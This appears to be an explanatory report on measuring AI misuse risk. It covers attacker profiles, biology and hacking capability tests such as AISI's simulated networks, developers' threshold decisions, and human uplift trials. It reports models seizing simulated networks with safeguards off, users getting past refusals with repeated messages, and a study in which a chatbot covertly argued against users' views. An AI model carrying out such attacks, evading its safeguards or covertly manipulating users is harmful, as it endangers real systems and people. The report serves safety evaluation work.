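| Technical sophistication | Skill in using and adapting AI | Uses existing interfaces | Extends what the field thinks possible |
| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the harmful field without AI | None | Intuitive mastery |
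| Organisational capacity | How the people involved divide and direct the work | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more |
| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and facilities already available | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Money to acquire what is missing | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Time for preparation and execution | Under 24 hours | Six months or more |

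Zhang bases the financial tiers on what past attackers spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000, and Aum's sarin programme about $69 million. Planning times also varied widely, from ten days or less in about one in five of the American cases to more than nine months in a quarter of them.

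Separate ratings help because small actors are often strong in one respect and weak in another. Zhang contrasts a radicalised researcher with a group of five criminals. The researcher has graduate training, access to a university laboratory and several months, but almost no money. The criminals have more money and better AI skills, but they know little about their targets and want to finish within a week. Both might be rated "moderately capable" overall, but they call for different tests. The researcher needs little basic explanation, so a test for that case should use participants with real expertise and measure whether AI helps them to plan. A test for the criminals should measure whether AI can supply the knowledge they lack.

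The scheme leaves out how many actors want to do harm, so it cannot show how likely an attack is. It also allows 12,500 combinations of tiers. A developer could test only a handful, and might choose the ones in which its model looks safest. To prevent this, Zhang proposes that developers commit to their choice before they run the tests, much as medical researchers publish a plan before a trial.

Anthropic has become somewhat more precise. The version that Zhang surveyed referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the current example, from a May 2026 revision, specifies a budget and PhDs but no time limit. Zhang finds less progress among major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, which have mostly not published descriptions of the attackers they have in mind. These developers have the most reason to do this work before release, because they cannot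 withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

### Why developers leave room for judgement

Developers defend some vagueness by arguing that rigid rules have worked badly. Anthropic's first policy required tests at least every three months, and the company finished one round three days late because its staff were improving the method. Its review of that first year concluded that the policy needed more flexibility (Anthropic, 2026). The company extended the interval to six months. It also dropped several detailed instructions, such as a rule that testers use 1% of a model's computing budget to draw out its abilities, because new research can quickly make a method obsolete. It argued that tests chosen in advance may miss emerging risks or set off an alarm too early.

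Anthropic now applies similar reasoning to safeguards. It found a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid", so it asks developers for a strong argument that particular kinds of actor will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment" because its automated tests only approximate the capability that matters. It also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capability, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. Judgment can make a developer more or less cautious. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out.

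These are good reasons not to fix the tests and safeguards years ahead, but they don't justify being vague about the attacker. A company can say it is worried about two science graduates with $20,000 and six months, and still use its judgement about whether a model would help them enough.

Competition is another, more contentious reason for flexibility. Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and will not commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only after concluding that this would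 not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It promises to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival.

Companies that profit from releasing models still decide whether these arguments are strong enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of their internal safety group. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment, and thinks that third parties should eventually judge whether a developer's case is strong enough.

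Murray and colleagues have a more basic objection, which would apply even with independent judges. Thresholds measure what a model can do, so a developer that adds safeguards cannot tell how much risk the safeguards remove or whether they are sufficient. In the three-stage example, a developer might correctly find that its model raises the chance of success at the second stage from 0.1 to 0.4, and still not know whether the chance of a successful attack with the safeguards in place is 4% or zero. Murray and colleagues therefore try to estimate the risk itself.

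## Tests of what AI models can do

Developers and governments run capability evaluations to measure what a model can do, which is the starting point for both thresholds and estimates of risk. The simplest are question sets, in which testers compare a model's written answers with an expert's. In an agent task, the model gets a computer and a problem that takes many steps to solve. Testers use a simulated company network, or cyber range, to see whether a model can carry out a whole attack instead of one piece of it. In expert probing, often called red-teaming, a specialist questions the model freely and judges how dangerous its help would be.

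A question set is cheap, and testers can repeat it exactly on every new model, but it measures little besides knowledge. A specialist who probes a model can follow up on a worrying answer, but another specialist might ask different questions or judge the same answers more harshly. Brent and McKelvey's conversations with three models about a virology task had this weakness, since readers had to trust their judgment that the advice was accurate. A simulated network gives a clearer result, because the model either takes control of it or doesn't, but building one can take months.

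### Biology and weapons

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems that a beginner in virology would normally take to a more experienced colleague. Virologists who answered questions in their own specialities, with access to the internet, averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the study, scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of them.

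The virologists' average score of 22% understates how much they knew. The researchers designed the questions so that a web search would not answer them, and gave credit only when a person picked every correct statement and no wrong ones. The comparison with o3 is still fair because the same rule applied to o3, which got more than half of the questions wrong.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, has compared models with PhD-level scientists on its own tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found the best models up to 90% better than these experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. That figure is relative, so if the experts had scored 40%, a model 90% better would have scored 76%. Newer models probably do better.

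These results weaken one part of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's case. She expects a novice's trouble to begin when laboratory work goes wrong, and models now give better advice about such problems than many specialists do. But the people who wrote the test questions had already noticed the fault and clearly described the relevant details. A novice may overlook the fault or leave out the detail that matters. Written tests also don't measure whether a novice can do the work by hand, so researchers have run trials with human participants as well.

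A low score on a biology test is more informative than a high one. A model that cannot answer a specialist's questions is unlikely to guide a beginner through a project, but even a high-scoring model might be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience.

Weapons engineering, on which Anthropic published evaluations in September 2026, has a similar gap between advice and a working weapon. Testers can score a design, a calculation or a piece of software on a computer, but the score doesn't measure whether someone could obtain the parts, build the weapon and get it to work in the field.

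### Single hacking tasks

Hacking is easier to test realistically because a model can do the real activity during the test. AISI has measured it since 2023, mostly with short tasks modelled on "capture the flag" competitions, in which hackers break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden marker. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels of difficulty. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Apprentice tasks require one to three years of security experience, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten.

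No model completed an expert-level cyber task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But only eight tasks are expert-level in the 70-task version that AISI uses to compare models over time, so each is worth 12.5 percentage points of the expert score.

Researchers also measure progress by the length of the jobs that models can finish, based on how long a person would need to do them. METR, a non-profit research group, estimates that this length has doubled every 4.2 months for software engineering since late 2024. AISI gets a similar figure for hacking. If that pace continued, a length of one hour would grow to about seven hours in a year.

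A model that scores perfectly on short tasks may still be unable to carry out an attack. An intruder has to move from one machine to the next, remember what worked and recover from dead ends, often for days. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the competition puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced systems and poorly represented defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore began to build whole networks.

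### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a simulation of a small, weakly defended company with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. The model begins with access to the network, so the test does not cover breaking in.

AISI reported that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps and never finished.

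On a test like this, a modest gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase how often a model finishes. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that passed each step 96% of the time would finish 27% of its attempts, and one that passed each step 99% of the time would finish 72%. Real steps vary in difficulty, but this arithmetic helps explain how, within a few months, models can go from never finishing an attack to finishing most of their attempts.

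By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that the newer version had also solved Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, which the earlier version had never done. The improvement on The Last Ones could easily be chance, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. It is more telling that a rival company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also finished The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported AISI's view that the recent gains were not confined to a single family of models.

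Nobody was defending The Last Ones in the April test, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable networks on its own, but could not be sure whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. AISI also expected that tests on undefended networks would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

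Mythos Preview would probably have scored higher with more computing time. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write), and the model was still improving when it reached the cap.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Earlier networks contained a deliberate weak path for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a test of whether a model can find a path that nobody intentionally put there.

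AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed. Their one objective was to gain administrative control of the research division's systems on the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. They were given no instructions for doing so.

| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Successful attacks |
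|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
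| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The December result of twelve successes in twelve runs implies a true success rate above roughly 74%, at the 95% confidence level. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run cost an estimated $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

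At $168 a run, an amateur with $1,000, RAND's lowest tier of attacker, could pay for five runs. But AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, and an amateur could not have bought access to those versions.

The network was also easier to attack than a well-run company's would be, in several ways listed in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. AISI had turned off one set of Windows defences because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the most recent security updates. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so the result provides little evidence of whether they could have got past the perimeter.

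Some of the other differences between Zero Energy and real companies could make real attacks either harder or easier. Zero Energy was small, had no real users and ran entirely on its own machines, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services, which the test did not cover. But real companies also have forgotten old systems and employees whom an attacker can deceive, and Zero Energy had neither. AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could have improved the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is the most important question for a small criminal group.

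The absence of defenders is the most serious of these limits, but how much it matters depends on how quickly real defenders react. GPT-6.2 Astra usually finished in less than a day, while intruders in Mandiant's data went unnoticed for a median of 14 days. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because an AI model that makes no effort to hide might set off alarms much sooner than a careful human would. They still suggest that an organisation cannot count on its staff to stop an attack this fast unless somebody is watching at night and has the authority to act.

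Tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates the security risks of AI models, suggest that the models are relatively weak at avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 100% at finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for avoiding detection was 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

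### Whether the models are "Critical"

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking when it launched the model in November, and AISI thinks its results support this rating for both Astra models. Irregular's finding seems to count against the rating, because OpenAI defines Critical in terms of hardened targets.

Zero Energy was a single simulated network, so testing on it cannot establish that a model could break into many well-protected real systems, which is one way to reach OpenAI's threshold. Another is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal, which is much closer to what AISI observed. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do any of this in its earlier networks.

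Whether Zero Energy counts as hardened is a matter of degree. It followed many recommended security practices and had no planted weakness, but some of its defences were turned off and nobody was on duty. Irregular may have used a stricter standard for that term. Neither test can rule out much, so the Critical rating is the sensible choice, but it does not show that the models can break into any well-protected company.

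The NCSC issued *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the day AISI published its results, while that argument was still unsettled. In it, the agency tells all organisations that progress in frontier AI has changed their risks.

### Decisions under doubt

Developers have increasingly had to act on test results that do not settle whether a model is dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model could significantly help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, but it adopted stronger protections because it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. The protections included filters aimed narrowly at weapons-related requests and tighter security against theft of the model.

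The argument for acting without proof is that waiting for it might have meant waiting until there was an attack, which would be far worse than refusing some biologists' harmless questions. Critics can fairly answer that "we cannot rule it out" is a low bar, which almost any capable model will eventually meet. Outsiders also can't tell from the phrase whether a company like Anthropic thinks the danger is 1% likely or 50%.

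OpenAI reasoned similarly about hacking in 2026. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, but Astra did well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out that level. OpenAI then trained Astra to refuse more reliably. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers high-risk, monitors Astra's full record of work, including its written reasoning, and blocks internal use until the model has passed an evaluation of its own conduct.

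GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in AISI's hacking tests show what it can do without its safeguards, but not how often a criminal with an ordinary account would get the same help. OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate comes from a fixed collection of tricks, and people will invent others. For a model that anyone can download, the hacking score is the better guide to the danger, because users can remove the safeguards. Such models are only months behind the leading closed ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open-weight Chinese model matched a leading closed model from June on three new networks, although neither completed the hardest one.

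Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence, noted that sceptics point to GPT-5.5, which performed about as well on a range of hacking tests and whose launch led to no catastrophe. This is a reasonable objection to treating a test score as a forecast of disaster, but a weaker argument that the caution was unnecessary, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards, defenders had some warning, and victims can take months to discover a break-in.

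Anthropic warned in 2026 that it may soon be impossible to rule out that a model has reached its next biology threshold, which covers new weapons. This is partly because models already do so well on existing tests that a good score no longer separates a safe model from a dangerous one. Harder tests need questions that only a few specialists can write or mark, and nobody can ethically check the answers by making a weapon. AISI could replace a hacking test that had become too easy by spending five months on a new network, but biologists have no equivalent way to replace their tests.

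The same difficulty already affects the threshold for novices. Once a developer assumes that every new model has crossed it, test scores no longer determine which models get stronger protection. The developer then needs evidence about how well the protections work and what novices accomplish with the model's help.

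## Experiments that give people AI assistance

Uplift trials are the most direct way to find out what people accomplish with a model's help. Researchers recruit volunteers who resemble the actor in a threat model, randomly assign them to work with or without AI, and compare the results. A trial measures both success rates in the definition of uplift, with AI and without it, while a test of the model alone gives only the model's score. Trials also capture the effects of people's own contributions and mistakes, such as asking a poor question, trusting a wrong answer or dropping a sample.

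Random assignment is important because people who choose to use AI may be younger, keener or better at finding things out than people who don't, and might have done better anyway. Assigning access at random tends to even out these differences, so any large gap in results between the groups probably comes from the AI. The comparison group normally keeps internet access, because an attacker without AI would still have search engines, textbooks and videos.

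Until recently, few developers ran these experiments. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven leading developers and listed a trial at only one, Anthropic. Anthropic had given groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Groups that small can reveal only very large effects. Bigger trials have since reported results in biology, hacking and persuasion.

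### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial to use real laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. Four in five were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. They were novices in OpenAI's sense of people with a basic technical background, rather than complete beginners.

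*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 77 participants had AI and the internet, and 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions, equal to about a month of full-time work. They used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and let them try as often as they liked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

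Hong and colleagues registered their main question before the work began, which stopped them from choosing the most striking result afterwards. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

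The results on the separate tasks look somewhat better for AI, with the AI group succeeding more often in four of the five. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. A gap that large in AI's favour would occur about 6% of the time even if AI made no difference. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and less likely to arise by chance. But that comparison excludes everyone who dropped out, so it loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

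After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is about an 85% probability that AI helps at all. Because they chose this analysis late, it deserves less weight than the main result, but it uses far more of the data. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, and a fivefold benefit is very unlikely, at least for those people and models.

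They also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people passed each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. AI apparently helped people get started and keep going, though it didn't usually help them finish within eight weeks, and a real attacker might have longer.

The trial's main weakness is low statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Its designers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. The tasks proved much harder, which left only nine successes to compare. The trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%. The result is good evidence against the dramatic uplift that many people feared in 2025, but weak evidence against a doubling of the success rate.

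*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports an earlier and even smaller study, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees who had never worked in a laboratory carried out an exercise with bacteria. The pilot could test the method, but it had too few participants to settle whether AI helps novices do laboratory work.

Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Heavier users of AI were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for Hong and colleagues to check.

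### Biology on a computer

Novices gain much more from AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, switching between working with AI and without it. Another 47, with scientific and programming backgrounds, typically did one longer task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most complex tasks and could use several leading models from the first half of 2025.

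AI raised participants' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure compares the two groups' odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Vaccaro and colleagues would measure uplift as the ratio of the success rates themselves, which is about 3.5 and still a large effect.

Novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical laboratory questions on which specialists average 22%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, compared with 31% for experts. On three of the four tests that allowed the comparison, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

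The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, AI alone scored 49.2%, and people using AI scored 25.3%. On another set, about laboratory research, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. More than four in five participants tried to verify the models' answers. But a novice who overrules a more accurate model loses marks, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more tended to do better.

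One notable exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general-knowledge exam on which people with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Some of its questions were available in full online, and a few participants found them. The researchers stopped collecting answers to the exam early for that reason, but the result is still weak evidence that novices with AI do better than the models alone.

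AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where participants scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper on which the task was based, and they suspect that this removed most of AI's benefit. If they are right, much of the gain on the other tests came from help with finding and understanding information. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because a mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the task.

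Ten people answered most of the study's written questions, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed order rather than a random one. Using the same people in both conditions removes the effect of differences in ability, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general.

AISI found a similar result with a longer writing task. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, novices with access to AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as novices who had only the internet. Someone still has to carry out the protocol, and much can go wrong at that point, as Active Site's participants showed.

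### Trained biologists with newer models

Developers' own trials use newer models and better-qualified people. For its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave PhD-level biologists 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked each protocol at 18 points where a single mistake would make the procedure fail. The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 such mistakes. Those who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and five runs of Mythos Preview without a person averaged 4.0.

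Nobody produced a complete protocol, and even the best attempt had two fatal mistakes. The average on the graders' scale fell from 6.6 to 4.3, which is a clear improvement, but Anthropic regards a result as notable when the average falls below 1.8.

The comparisons are rough. Only six people worked without AI, and a group using the still older Opus 4.5 made fewer mistakes (5.6) than the group using Opus 4.6, perhaps because it had four days instead of three. Anthropic also notes that, even for experts, there is a large gap between having a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

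The company's later assessment of Claude Mythos 5 contains a more worrying result. Anthropic paired six PhD-level biologists with six experts in using AI and asked each pair to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The pairs took 16 hours to do work that the graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

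Anthropic took the generalists' top two places as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But with six pairs, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Nobody did the task without AI, so the graders could only guess how much time it saved. The exercise is still important because Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is about scarce specialists, and it would be worth repeating with far more teams.

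Five teams of three non-experts used the same model to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper, and every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers of both models complained that the models tended to propose elaborate designs rather than simple ones and presented speculation as confidently as established fact. In chemistry, non-specialists with Mythos 5 did significantly better than a group with only the internet, but the model helped people with existing expertise more. It produces many good and bad ideas, and people who cannot tell them apart benefit less from it.

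### Why gains on paper shrink in the laboratory

The contrast between written and physical tasks is clearest when the results are side by side. The percentages for the laboratory tasks are the share of people who succeeded, and those for the other tasks are average scores.

| Study | Task | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory: all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |
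| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Computer: practical virology questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.43 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Computer: questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 3.97 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Computer: long virology task, key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.92 |

The contrast is partly arithmetic, because a success rate of 55.3% cannot double, while a score of 5.1% on questions designed to defeat a web search has plenty of room to rise. Participants in the laboratory also had good alternatives to AI, such as videos, which show what a correctly performed technique looks like much better than a paragraph of text does.

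The main reason AI helps more on written tests than in laboratories is that a model can answer a written test by itself. A participant can copy the answer without understanding it, and is better off not changing it. In a laboratory, the participant has to act on the answer, notice when something looks wrong, and describe the problem well enough for the model to diagnose it. Forty per cent of Active Site's AI group never uploaded an image. Errors also matter more in a laboratory than in an exam. Some graders would give 90% of the marks to a plan that is 90% right, but that plan may produce nothing when someone carries it out.

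The trial's records don't fully support the idea that poor manual skill held the novices back. In a study for SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the notebooks and AI conversations. They focused on the one task that the AI group completed less often than the other group. That task begins with planning on a computer, where a model ought to be most useful.

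Of the 60 people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials, 12 completed the task. The notebooks showed that 31 of the 60 had started their last attempt with a plan that could not work. The 12 successes came from the other 29, a success rate of 41%. Hong and colleagues had originally recorded 56 of the 60 as making the right request, which implied a success rate about half as high and made the practical work look like the obstacle.

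The 41% probably overstates what the rest of the group could do, because people who plan well may also be better at hands-on work. The model wasn't to blame for every bad plan, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also answer badly worded questions better. Some of the 2025 gap between performance on paper and in practice therefore came from shortcomings in the models' knowledge that are now shrinking.

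These results give some support to both sides of the dispute over tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had argued that novices would fail to notice wrong instructions, and many did fail to notice them. But more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells using only the internet, although this was thought to require a teacher. The next laboratory trial will probably show larger gains than the last one, but they are unlikely to match the gains on written tests, because better advice doesn't help with the purely manual part of the work.

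### Hacking with an assistant

The main trial of AI assistance for hacking so far did not show large gains, though one might expect them because hacking involves no manual work. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills, but none were expert attackers. Half had AI models from 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The participants worked on three simulated end-to-end attacks.

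On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers divided the trial's 157 participants by skill as well as by access to AI, which left small groups. With 40 people in each group, for example, an 18-point difference between completion rates near 50% has a margin of error of about 21 points.

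Novices gained most on the opening questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, a mixture of basic skill and encouragement to carry on. AI helped Active Site's participants through the early steps in a similar way. If this pattern holds up, the main effect of those models was to get people started who would otherwise have given up at once. That could increase the number of attempted attacks without improving their quality much.

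Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, although these differences could also be due to chance. The larger gain for novices is unsurprising, since a person who can already do an easy task has little to learn from an assistant. The chemistry exercises with Mythos 5 suggested that more skilled people gained more, but they involved much harder problems, where an expert's judgement about which suggestions to pursue matters more.

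Half of the AI users in the RAND trial encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages to get an answer. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. This is the right test for a criminal with an ordinary account, but it understates what someone could do with a model that never refuses. In the Scale AI study, nearly 90% of AI users showed no sign of trouble with safeguards. The two findings are hard to compare because RAND's participants were trying to carry out attacks, while Scale AI's were mostly answering exam questions.

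Age is a bigger problem for this trial than for any of the others. Its participants used AI as an adviser and did the attack themselves, because no model available to them could carry it out alone. The OpenAI models that later took over the simulated network Zero Energy, with their safeguards off, needed no human help. A novice using such a system would only have to choose a target and wait. Against networks like that one, AI could make nearly all the difference between failure and success for novices, so the RAND figures should not reassure anyone about current models.

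### Persuasion and what it implies for fraud

An AI model can hold a persuasive conversation itself, so it does not need to teach its user anything. Persuasion experiments therefore compare AI with human persuaders or with other ways of using AI. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was better than debate champions at changing people's minds and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

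In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a slower, more secretive approach on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinions by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

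The donation result is the most directly relevant to fraud because people gave their own money. It suggests that a criminal with a capable model doesn't need to be persuasive or hire people who are. The covert chatbot result suggests that mere exposure has little effect and that a model has to engage people on the specific issue. This limit offers little protection against fraud, since a fraudster eventually has to ask for the money directly.

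Neither experiment measures fraud. Participants had agreed to take part in research, whereas a fraudster has to find victims, get them to reply and collect the payment without being caught. A small change in the average can also matter to a fraudster. One who contacts 10,000 people and raises the share who pay from 0.1% to 0.2% gains ten more victims. In an experiment with 3,160 participants split into two equal groups, the same change would amount to one or two people, too few to detect.

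### Volunteers and attackers

No ethics board would let researchers recruit people who want to hurt others, so all of these trials rely on substitutes. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and forbade them to study the tasks at home. Someone with a cause or a grudge might work every evening for a year, and could learn to use AI much better than the trial's four hours of training allowed.

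However, volunteers have advantages that attackers lack. Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and they did not have to hide from anyone. They also did the tasks separately and did not have to join them into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that any participant could have set up a laboratory or completed a real project independently. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world.

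An average may also be the wrong thing to measure, because attackers are not a random sample of students. The few who persist for months are likely to resemble the best participants more than the typical one. Five people in Active Site's internet group completed the core tasks without AI or a teacher, in the equivalent of a month's work. These were controlled exercises with a harmless virus, far short of a weapon, but they show how widely novices differ. A trial of 153 people provides little evidence about how AI affects the most able one in a hundred.

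Trained scientists also pose a danger. Someone like the researcher in the FBI's account of the anthrax letters starts much closer to success than a novice and may need help with only one or two stages. METR's author considers trials with experts essential but expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit, success at original research is difficult to define, and the work would need closer supervision.

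### Trials that keep pace with the models

Companies released four new frontier models while Active Site's trial was running, and the trial's results appeared six months after its last session. Developers usually have only days or weeks between the end of training and a planned release. A trial can therefore rarely inform the decision to release the model it tests.

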